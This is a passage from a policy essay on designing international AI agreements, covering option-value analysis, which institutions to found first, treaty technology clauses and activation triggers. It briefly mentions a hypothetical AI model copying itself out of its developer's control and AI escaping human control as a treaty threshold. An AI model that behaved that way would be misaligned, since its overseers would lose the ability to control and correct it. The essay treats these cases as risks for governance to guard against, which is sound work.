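Officials may doubt the probabilities, so it helps to find the point at which the best choice changes. If the chance of "neither" stays at 0.2 and the chance of A is *p*, the chance of B is 0.8 − *p*. The specialised body is then worth 10*p* − 3 − 4(0.8 − *p*), or 14*p* − 6.2, which exceeds 2.8 when *p* is above about 0.64. A government that puts the chance of A at 40 percent and one that puts it at 60 percent would therefore make the same choice, and need not settle their disagreement first.

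The choice also depends on the treaty's terms. If the treaty let members close the specialised body instead of converting it, they would save the 4 units when B matured. The specialised body would then be worth 2, and it would be the better choice if A's probability were above 0.58.

Governments could also combine the two designs by founding the general body now and adding a specialised unit for A only if A matures. The unit costs another 3 and raises the yield from 6 to 10. The table compares this staged plan with the alternatives. One alternative is to wait to see which tool matures and then found the best body for it, but starting late loses half the benefit.

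| Plan | Result if A matures | Result if B matures | Result if neither does | Expected value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General body | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Specialised body for A | 7 | −7 | −3 | 0.8 | 11 |
| General body, with a unit for A if A matures | 5 | 4 | −2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Wait, losing half the benefit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The staged plan is worth half a unit more than the general body alone. This difference is an option value, the benefit of preparing now to be able to act later. In another chapter of Marchau's textbook, Richard de Neufville and Kim Smet define an option as the right, but not the obligation, to take some action at some cost over some period. Their example is a parking garage modelled on a real design in England. The conventional plan was a large garage of fixed size. The flexible plan was a smaller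 garage with columns and footings strong enough for the owner to add floors if demand grew. The flexible plan cut the initial cost from $21.7 million to $18.1 million and raised the project's average value from $3.5 million to $10.5 million.

For an institution, the equivalent of strong footings might be a broad mandate, spare staff positions and a budget that can grow. But while the garage's owner can decide alone to add a floor, an international body may need every member's consent to add a unit. If adding the unit takes a new negotiation, the members have paid for these preparations without getting the option to expand.

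The last column of the table uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any plan could achieve in the same future. If B matures, for example, the specialised body loses 7 while the general body gains 4, so the specialised body has a regret of 11. The minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. The rule is useful when parties cannot agree on a forecast, but the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they had left out the future in which B matures, the general and specialised bodies would have tied, each with a greatest regret of 3.

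### When waiting is worth more

Waiting would be the best plan in the example if delay did not reduce the benefit. Governments would found the right body for whichever tool matured and spend nothing if neither did, for an expected value of 4.7. The staged plan is better if delay would reduce the benefit by more than about 21 percent, so the decision depends on how much harm the adoption gap would do.

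A firm that can't recover the money it spends on a factory can gain by waiting to see whether the factory will be profitable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent interest rate, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

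Pindyck finds that the firm should build at once rather than wait if the factory costs less than $642, because a year's lost sales would then outweigh the advantage of avoiding a bad investment. The same reasoning favours founding cheap institutions early and delaying expensive ones.

For a large project with continually changing prospects, the case for waiting can be much stronger. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculate that an investor may do best to hold off until the expected benefits are twice the cost. In their model, there is less reason to wait when the benefits are more likely to fall suddenly to zero, as when a competitor's invention makes a product worthless. A serious misuse of AI could have a similar effect on a coordinating institution if the harm occurred before the institution opened.

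Competition is another reason to hurry. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, show that an advantage to moving first can reduce or eliminate the value of waiting. Technical standards often give such an advantage. Once companies have built their record-keeping around one data format, it is hard to replace with a rival format, even if the rival is better.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait while the technology improves. In the model, greater uncertainty makes piloting and waiting more valuable but does not change the value of immediate deployment. Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive if the installed system will benefit from only a little of it. In one numerical case, where the installed system captures 20 percent of later improvements, immediate deployment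 is worth −0.098, a pilot 0.117, and waiting 0.014. If the system captures 80 percent, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose these numbers for illustration. The model covers one firm's own decision and leaves out strategic competition, but its lesson about flexible design also applies to treaties. The more easily an institution can adopt new tools, the safer it is to found it early.

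### Five candidates compared

Five candidates cover most of the needs the tools share. An incident channel is a staffed line on which governments and companies warn each other about serious AI incidents. A shared vocabulary and data format defines terms such as "training run" and specifies how hosts record their computing. An equipment approval panel sets the tests for monitoring devices and lists those that pass. A mutually trusted data center checks one side's confidential data without showing them to the other. A full inspectorate has its own staff and the right to enter sites.

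The table gives rough estimates, which governments would need to replace with their own. For comparison, Watney estimates that a US Center for AI Standards and Innovation able to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. A panel that only approves equipment would probably cost less.

| Candidate | Tools it depends on | Lead time | Cost | What governments could reuse if the tools never mature |
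|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | None | Months | Low | Nearly everything |
| Shared vocabulary and data format | None at first; later versions must fit what the tools record | About a year for a first version | Low | Most definitions, less of the data format |
| Equipment approval panel | Network devices, power sensors or secure chips | One to two years | Moderate | Staff and general test methods |
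| Mutually trusted data center | Recomputation, confidential computing or AI auditors | Several years | Very high | The building and ordinary computers |
| Full inspectorate | None for basic visits; devices for detailed checks | One to three years | High every year | Staff whose skills fit other work |

The next step is to compare how useful each option would be in four technological futures. In the first three, different tools become good enough for rivals to rely on. In the last, governments have only inspectors, cameras and satellites.

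| Candidate | Network devices mature | Secure chips or mathematical proofs mature | AI auditors mature | No new tool matures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | High | High | High | High |
| Shared vocabulary and data format | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Equipment approval panel | High | High for chips, low for proofs | Moderate | Low |
| Mutually trusted data center | High | High for chips, low for proofs | High | Low |
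| Full inspectorate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |

The incident channel comes first because it is cheap, depends on no new tool and would be useful even if governments never agreed to limit AI development. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how everyone would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, people would be having critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were making decisions. Other fields have prepared better. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies by fixed deadlines.

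The shared vocabulary comes second, and work on it should begin alongside the channel. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard classifications for nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to argue about what a report means during an emergency. AI incidents will be harder to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves the danger unclear. Psychological harm to users may build gradually, with no obvious moment to report it. A first version could cover the clear cases, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, and leave the rest for later revisions. The definitions are safer to settle early than the data format, which has to match what future devices record.

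The approval panel is third because most verification hardware would need its approval. It can start small, with a few experts from each side writing tests and trying them on existing pilots. If mathematical proofs replaced the hardware, governments would have spent a few years of salaries on the panel, but they would still have people who had learned to work with their counterparts.

The mutually trusted data center would be at least as useful as the panel in all four futures, and both verification schemes Harack and colleagues describe depend on one. It ranks below the panel because it costs far more and might not work. Harack and colleagues think that construction could plausibly start immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call developing such a facility, or discovering that it is infeasible, a major crux for AI verification.

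Location could be as difficult as security, since each government would distrust a site on the other's territory. Harack and colleagues lean towards a neutral host country, and suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if the facility were attacked. An existing building could save construction time, though inspecting it thoroughly might use up some of the time saved.

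If the data center project were divided into stages, governments could pay now for competing security designs, attacks on prototypes and talks with possible hosts, and commit to construction only if a design withstood the attacks. These early stages would cost a small fraction of the total and shorten the lead time if the project went ahead. Watney suggests a similar approach for institutions in general, chartering two or three organisations with the same mission but different methods, as the US defense research agency DARPA does with technical projects.

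The full inspectorate comes last, mainly because governments can set up schemes that rely on people comparatively quickly, so delay does less harm. Hundreds of inspectors hired today might also have the wrong skills, since someone trained to count chips may not be able to interpret a failed recomputation. A few dozen people who could run exercises and later train others would provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

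The order also reflects how the institutions depend on each other. CFG warns against picking single items from its list, because some fail without the others. Here the data center needs equipment that both sides have approved, the panel needs agreed definitions to write its tests, and inspectors need all of these to do more than a basic visit.

### What evidence would change the order

In Lempert's method, planners identify load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would make the plan fail, and choose signposts that would show those assumptions failing. The ranking above depends on the assumptions that governments have not yet agreed to restrict AI development, that no device is ready, and that preparation can still help for at least a few years.

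A signed agreement to pause training would make the inspectorate the first priority, because governments would need many inspectors within months to confirm that data centers had shut down. An agreement that allowed data centers to keep serving customers would instead make the panel and the trusted data center more urgent.

Results from the hardware pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing could also change the order. If one of the pilots produced few false alarms and withstood determined attacks, equipment approval would become the main cause of delay, so the panel should come first. If a prototype facility's secrets stayed protected from skilled attackers on both sides, that would justify starting construction of the data center. Practical zero-knowledge proofs for large AI models would weaken the case for both the data center and much of the panel's work.

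The time available may shorten. If officials came to expect a catastrophic misuse within a year, a data center that took three years to build would come too late to prevent it. They would do better to spend the money on the incident channel and on the inspectors they could train in time.

What to build first also depends on progress elsewhere. If the White House's steps towards a hotline with China succeed, further effort should go to the vocabulary its operators use, or to bringing in companies and other countries.

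### Bodies that are easy to found because they decide nothing

The ranking begins with the institutions that governments find easiest to accept. States readily agree to hotlines, glossaries and expert panels because these seldom oblige them to do anything. Ranking institutions by low cost and broad usefulness could therefore favour the ones that matter least.

This objection could change the result of the worked example, which assumed that the general body yields 6. At a yield of 3.5, the general body is no better than the specialised one, and below 2.5 it is not worth founding. A hotline that nobody has a duty to answer could easily yield less than that.

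By the stricter test in Tewari's model, a pilot is worth more than waiting only if the ability it builds raises the value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. A polished demonstration that teaches nothing transferable fails this test. Tewari also wants an organisation to specify which observable condition would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot, since a pilot without such a rule can consume money indefinitely.

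General bodies can pass if their founders give each one something to decide or enforce. The channel's rules could require members to report certain incidents within a set number of hours. The panel could be empowered to add a device to the approved list without asking its members again, and companies could be required to keep their records in the shared format. Mengesha would go further, with a public registry where governments and companies file what they would do in specified scenarios and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act.

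A body with stronger powers is harder to agree on but can still be worth attempting. Suppose every government would accept a weak general body yielding 3, which in the example is worth 0.4. The strong version yielding 6 is worth 2.8, so negotiators should try for it if they have better than a one-in-seven chance of success. If the talks fail, they can often fall back on the weak version.

A weak body can also do harm by giving governments an excuse to postpone a stronger one. Its founders can limit this harm by setting a closing date. For example, an approval panel that has published no test criteria after two years would lose its mandate unless the members voted to renew it.

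## Drafting an agreement that can take in new tools

An approval panel can list a device, but nobody has to install it unless governments have already agreed to admit whatever the panel approves. Negotiators who want that agreement early have to write it without knowing which devices will work. If they name today's devices, the text may be out of date before it takes effect, but promising only "appropriate" monitoring lets either government later refuse any device it dislikes.

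Treaty drafters usually allow for new tools by putting the main promises in a core that is hard to change and the technical details in annexes that are easier to change. The core can also contain a technology clause, which lets the parties add or replace a tool without renegotiating the agreement.

### What to settle now and what to leave to annexes

The core should cover the agreement's purpose, the main duties, the rules for making decisions, confidentiality and disputes. The purpose gives the parties a standard for judging whether a new tool is relevant. The decision rules have to come early because without them the parties must negotiate how to decide before they can decide anything. Most of these subjects also have details that can be settled later.

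| Subject | Core | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | The duty to stay below the limit and to report large training runs | The figure, and how to count towards it |
| Access | The duty to admit inspectors and approved tools | The list of tools and where the host fits them |
| Confidentiality | The kinds of information that no tool may reveal | What each tool records, and who keeps the records for how long |
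| Decisions | Who may change an annex, by what vote and how fast | The working procedures of the technical panel |
| Disputes | Deadlines for an explanation, and the next step if it fails to satisfy | Normal error rates; the order in which a host discloses more after a failed check |

Numerical limits go in an annex because they become outdated quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves runs below 10²² unsupervised. If the trend continued, a little over four years after signing, a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as able as one trained with 10²⁴ operations on the day of signing (3^4.2 is about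 100). Unsupervised runs would then be as dangerous as those the treaty had originally banned. The treaty would also restrict research to slow the trend, but it still lets officials change the limits.

Some technical changes also change what the parties agreed to. A network tap handles far more sensitive information than a power sensor, so a host that agreed to the sensor may feel cheated if the parties replace it with a tap. The core therefore needs a limit on what any tool may reveal, so that the parties can freely change the list of tools within that limit.

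### Chatham House's case for "off-the-shelf" treaties

In March 2026, the London policy institute Chatham House published the most direct argument for writing such texts in advance. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that competition between the United States and China makes a binding agreement close to impossible for now. They think a crisis, such as cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets, could suddenly change this. Leaders would then have little time, so they should have drafts ready instead of negotiating from scratch. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They also point out that an American-led draft on refrigerant gases was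 ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

They set three conditions for an off-the-shelf treaty:

1. **A settled core.** States fix the scope and function at the "zero draft" stage, the first full text. They agree on the main obligations, the wording and the means of implementation, and in general terms on compliance and enforcement.
2. **Modular adaptation.** The draft comes in components that governments can match to the sector, actors and institutions in the crisis, and they can amend it afterwards.
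3. **Ready means of implementation.** Those who carry out the agreement can use established enforcement mechanisms, either alone or alongside new ones.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest informal talks, perhaps around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, where officials can explore ideas without committing their governments. They also see it as an advantage that states drafting in calm conditions can postpone difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approve the treaty. But those questions are the most likely to hold up a deal in a crisis, so a draft that leaves them out saves time mainly on the parts that states would have agreed on quickly anyway.

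The third condition is easier to meet for incident response than for verification. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a UN technology office write protocols for cross-border incidents. Neither step needs a new treaty. For verification, however, no existing body has the right to install monitoring equipment in American and Chinese data centers.

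An off-the-shelf draft also differs from a standby agreement in that no government has signed it. Every government can still refuse it during the crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would depend on political will at the time. The parties to a standby agreement have already consented, so the only remaining decision is whether the trigger has been met. Getting that consent in advance is harder, and a draft may be the most that rival governments will accept at first.

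### How treaties change without starting again

The ozone treaties began with a framework convention, which sets general duties and lets the parties add more specific treaties, called protocols, later. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and two and a half years later they signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which limited particular chemicals. For AI, a framework could commit states to exchange information and develop verification together, and a later protocol could limit training. But states might never adopt that protocol, and the framework would then give the impression of an agreement without restricting anyone.

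The Montreal Protocol has a fast route and a slow route for changes. On the fast route, the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already covers. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail they can vote. The proposal then needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries with special status under the Protocol and a majority of the other parties. The result binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical takes the slow route, an amendment that governments have to ratify.

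The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took more than 25 months, taking effect on 10 August 1992. The parties adopted further adjustments in December 1995, and these also took eight months. The official notice, the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), gives 5 August 1996 as the date on which most of them would bind all parties.

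An AI agreement could copy the fast route for new figures and for better versions of listed tools. A new kind of tool would be more like a new chemical, so negotiators should list the kinds broadly at the start and include those that do not work yet, such as zero-knowledge proofs. The voting rule would not transfer to a treaty between the United States and China, because a two-thirds majority would require both parties to agree. Majority voting is also easier to accept for refrigerants than for equipment inside a rival's data center.

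The Protocol also lets a country subtract the chemicals it destroys from its production total, provided that it uses "technologies to be approved by the Parties". The drafters stated what the technology had to do and left the Parties to choose it later.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a clause on new monitoring methods. Its network detects explosions by measuring vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Article IV commits members to cooperate in examining other technologies, such as satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors, but they only have to adopt measures they agree on. A single vote against a formal amendment blocks it, although members can make smaller changes in operational manuals. The treaty has never entered into force, because some of the countries whose ratification it requires have not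 ratified, so nobody knows how the clause would work in practice. New monitoring methods would also be harder to add to an AI agreement, because most of the equipment has to go inside the host's building, whereas a seismometer can detect a nuclear test from another country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in a technical annex, which members can change by a simpler procedure than an amendment. If the executive council recommends a technical change, the change is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. In November 2019 the members added the Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. AI tools can change a great deal in that time, and an annex listing them would stay current only if members were willing to update it.

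Tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent, removes one common cause of delay. Under the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the members object, or members whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. The 1960 version required governments to accept each amendment actively, and the process was too slow to keep the rules current.

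Counting silence as consent can make approval much more likely. In the earlier invented example, a device needs eight approvals, each with a 90 percent chance of coming through within a year, so the chance of getting all eight is 43 percent. Suppose most failures are delays, and each body actively refuses only 2 percent of the time. If silence counts as consent, the chance of getting all eight rises to 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent. Shipping rules benefit because few governments care enough to object to a new lifeboat standard. Security services would examine every new monitoring device, so AI negotiators should expect more objections.

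Provisional application lets governments start using a treaty before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began this way in January 1948 and stayed provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Governments could keep many existing laws that conflicted with it, and could leave with 60 days' notice. If an AI agreement applied provisionally, governments could start exchanging site registers and testing equipment on the day they signed. Provisional application would be less useful for inspecting private data centers in countries whose existing laws did not permit it.

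Review conferences deal with larger questions. Scher and colleagues note that members have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but have adapted it through conferences every five years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have used similar meetings to add non-binding confidence-building measures. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years for AI and think the interval may have to be shorter. Even a yearly conference would be too slow to replace a broken device, so conferences can only supplement a technology clause.

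### MIRI's complete draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines some of these devices in an agreement about AI. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft has fifteen articles, each with commentary on its precedents. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are unwilling to sign it now, but want a text ready for rapid adoption if leaders change their minds.

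Article VII requires hosts to accept continuous monitoring of any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. It names six methods:

- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips, which may include a remote off switch
- declarations of what the chips are doing
- repeat runs of declared work to check the declarations

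The list is explicitly open-ended. A technical body chooses the methods and can update them, and may also restrict the bandwidth between chips or require different methods at sensitive sites. An executive council oversees this body. The council's only members at first are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body can therefore adopt a new method without every signatory's agreement, as long as neither country vetoes it.

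In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change certain rules immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This power covers the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. It does not cover verification methods, so the head could not use it to replace a device that someone had learned to fool.

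The draft has a different safeguard for that case. If the technical body concludes that current methods no longer give enough assurance, the host has to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they are off. This gives the host a strong reason to accept a better tool. But the council's veto has no exception for such a finding, so the United States or China could apparently block a shutdown of its own data centers.

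The same problem affects inspections of suspicious sites. These need consensus in the council, so either power can refuse an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The default that negotiators choose therefore determines who benefits from a deadlock.

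Confidentiality could be a greater obstacle. A developer planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The body must protect commercial secrets but also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential models and training processes. Tools that release only a verdict might satisfy both governments, but the core would have to let the verdict replace the underlying data.

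Countries outside the council have little influence over changes. The United States and China could amend the main text between themselves, and the amendment would bind every other party. A country that disagreed could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters first. This arrangement is fast because so few countries have to agree. Requiring separate majorities of developing countries and other countries, as the Montreal Protocol does, is slower but gives smaller countries more reason to accept a result they dislike.

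Several of the most technical parts are still blank. Bracketed notes leave it to future annexes to define an AI chip precisely, list chipmaking equipment and describe how to monitor factories. A small team could write the core of a treaty, but writing these annexes will require engineers and tests on real equipment.

### The pandemic annex that is still missing

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have tried adopting a core agreement while leaving a difficult annex open. According to WHO, they adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but they postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under PABS, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them.

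The members had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026. By mid-November they had held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and had planned more for January, February and March. They now aim to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement cannot be implemented without the annex, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Countries cannot sign until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement.

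Some of the open questions are technical. After the eighth round in September, negotiators had not settled the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the role of laboratories and databases, or the make-up of an advisory group, according to the advocacy group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A few delegations told Third World Network that the stakes were too high to rush.

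The main dispute is over what each side gets. African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits have equal status. They propose that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers gain access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the start of the September round wanted binding contracts. Just before that round, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (2026).

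The November round went better. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits. At the opening, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had urged negotiators to accept a workable system that they could strengthen with experience, rather than seek a perfect one. That is good advice about technical details, but harder to follow for a country that fears it will give up its samples now and never receive the vaccines.

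PABS is formally an annex, but it covers what states give and receive under the agreement. An AI treaty would have the same problem if negotiators postponed deciding what a state receives for admitting inspectors, such as access to advanced chips. The rest of the treaty would then be delayed until they answered Lizzi Lee's question about China's incentive to cooperate while the United States restricts its computing power.

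Letting the rest of an agreement take effect first would avoid this, but some parties would lose leverage. A country that begins sharing pathogens before anyone has promised it vaccines has less to bargain with. An AI agreement could therefore start with the parts that help both sides about equally, such as an incident channel, and begin inspections at the same time as whatever a state receives for accepting them. Two governments could settle a list of terms faster than WHO's nearly 200 members, though they would have no third party to broker a compromise unless they invited one. They would also have less time, because developers may release several generations of AI models during a delay as long as the pandemic annex's.

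### A short technology clause and three tests

The following clause is a starting point for an agreement between two states. A joint panel handles the equipment tests, and the time limits are illustrative.

1. Annex A lists the tools that a host must admit and what each may report. A tool can be a device, a procedure or a mathematical proof.
2. No tool may reveal information that the confidentiality article protects.
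3. Either party may propose a tool. The panel tests it and reports within 60 days. A tool that passes joins Annex A after 30 more days, unless a party objects in writing and gives reasons.
4. A party that objects must accept the substitute in Annex B for as long as its objection stands.
5. Either party may suspend a tool at once if it shows the panel evidence that the tool leaks secrets or reports falsely. If the substitute is not working within 72 hours, the host switches off the chips that the tool was monitoring.

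Suppose engineers develop a network tap that raises a tenth as many false alarms as the current one. If it passes its tests and nobody objects, it joins the list within 90 days, compared with about eight months for a Montreal adjustment. The broad definition in the first paragraph would also let a mathematical proof replace a device. But the clause only adds tools, so hosts would end up with old and new equipment side by side. The panel should therefore name the tool that each new one replaces, and let the host remove the old one after both have run together for a trial period. A tool that is better because it reveals more than the confidentiality article allows would still need an amendment to the core. That will sometimes keep out a useful tool, but without a limit on what tools can reveal, a host could not know what it was agreeing to.

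**A compromised tool.** Suppose the inspecting party suspends a sensor after learning that someone can make it report falsely. Within the 72-hour limit, a data center with 10,000 chips can supply 720,000 chip-hours. The forbidden training run in the earlier example needed 2 million, so three suspensions would be enough to complete it. A center with 100,000 chips would need only 20 hours. The clause should instead limit unmonitored computing, for instance to 100,000 chip-hours per site each year. The smaller site would then have ten hours to start the substitute, and the larger one would have one hour. That is too short to bring in inspectors, so the largest sites would need a second tool of a different design already running.

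The parties would also have to recheck what the faulty sensor reported before anyone noticed the fault. If the agreement required the host to keep its original records, another tool could examine a sample of them. A false accusation could force a rival to switch off a data center, so the panel should be able to end a suspension quickly when the evidence is weak.

A party can veto a new tool, but it must then accept a substitute that gives the inspecting party at least as much information, even if the substitute is more of a burden on the host. Suppose the United States proposes signed reports from chips, and China objects because an American company designs the chips. China could keep the reports out of its data centers, but would have to accept the substitute, perhaps a network tap and daily visits from inspectors. A government that truly fears sabotage may think this worthwhile. If Annex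 B offered only a monthly visit as the substitute, a government with something to hide would object to every good tool.

A party could also block a tool without objecting, by having its experts on the panel stall the tests. Listing an untested device when the deadline passed would be dangerous, so the clause should name a neutral laboratory to finish the tests. No clause can stop a government from leaving the agreement, but a long notice period gives the other side time to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and MIRI's draft requires twelve months.

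Negotiators can leave most of Annex A empty at first, because they have agreed how to fill it. They need to fill in Annex B from the start, because neither government can judge the value of its right to refuse a tool until it knows what it must accept if it refuses.

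## Deciding what activates the agreement

With the annexes filled in, the parties can still disagree about when the limits on AI should start. A standby agreement needs a trigger, and drafters can easily confuse two kinds. A danger trigger is a capability or incident that makes restraint necessary, such as a model that can attack a power grid without human help. A readiness trigger is a tool passing agreed tests. The earlier promise to admit a monitoring device within ninety days of a panel finding it reliable has only a readiness trigger, so it gives inspectors access but does not determine when anyone must stop training.

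| | No tool has passed its tests | A tool has passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has found a danger** | The parties keep preparing | Hosts install the tool and run it on trial, with no limits in force |
| **The parties have found a danger** | Limits start, and inspectors confirm that chips are off | Limits start, and permitted work continues under monitoring |

Danger without readiness is much more expensive than readiness without danger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a shutdown as a last resort because the host also loses the income from running existing models. When there is readiness without danger, the trial shows how often the tool raises false alarms in ordinary use. But hosts bear the trial's expense and the risk of leaks before they get any restraint in return, so some will want to postpone it.

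An agreement that requires both a danger trigger and a readiness trigger starts only when the later one is met. If a dangerous capability appears in month 18 and the tool passes its tests in month 30, developers have a year to exploit the capability. A government that wants to avoid limits can also delay them by stalling the tests. Giving each trigger its own effect is safer. The danger trigger starts the limits, with whatever verification exists at the time, and the readiness trigger changes how inspectors check them.

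### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

AI companies were early users of danger triggers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes their "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a "tripwire" capability. In a late 2024 TIME article, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a version for governments. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set that threshold.

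Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned this into a fuller proposal in March 2025:

1. The institutes set a threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, and revise it as needed. The proposal gives no figure.
2. Above the threshold, public bodies audit the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors, possibly private, check the developer's information security and its management of risk.
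3. The institutes may also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
4. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses.

Only the model audit leads to a pause. Scholefield and colleagues attach no consequence to a failed security or governance audit, although poor security could let someone steal a dangerous model. They also don't specify how a pause would end.

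The proposal is unclear about doubtful cases. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the pause follows a finding that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. A model that leaves them unsure meets neither condition. Since testing is an immature science, this could happen with many models, and the treaty would have to specify whether their training may continue.

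The institutes might also have to judge their own countries' companies. Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests may be possible only in the country that developed the model, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China had no official institute when they wrote, though five Chinese organisations together performed similar functions.

The TIME article suggests letting developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. No current test could establish a figure that small. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering biology questions correctly is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon.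 Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and designing practical tests from there.

### Whether training compute still tracks danger

Regulators like training compute as a threshold because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass this mark within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

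A fixed threshold therefore catches more ordinary models over time, and it misses a growing number of dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's treaty paper cites a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement would fall to the EU's threshold in a year at the tenfold rate. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, it would do so in about seven months or a little over three years.

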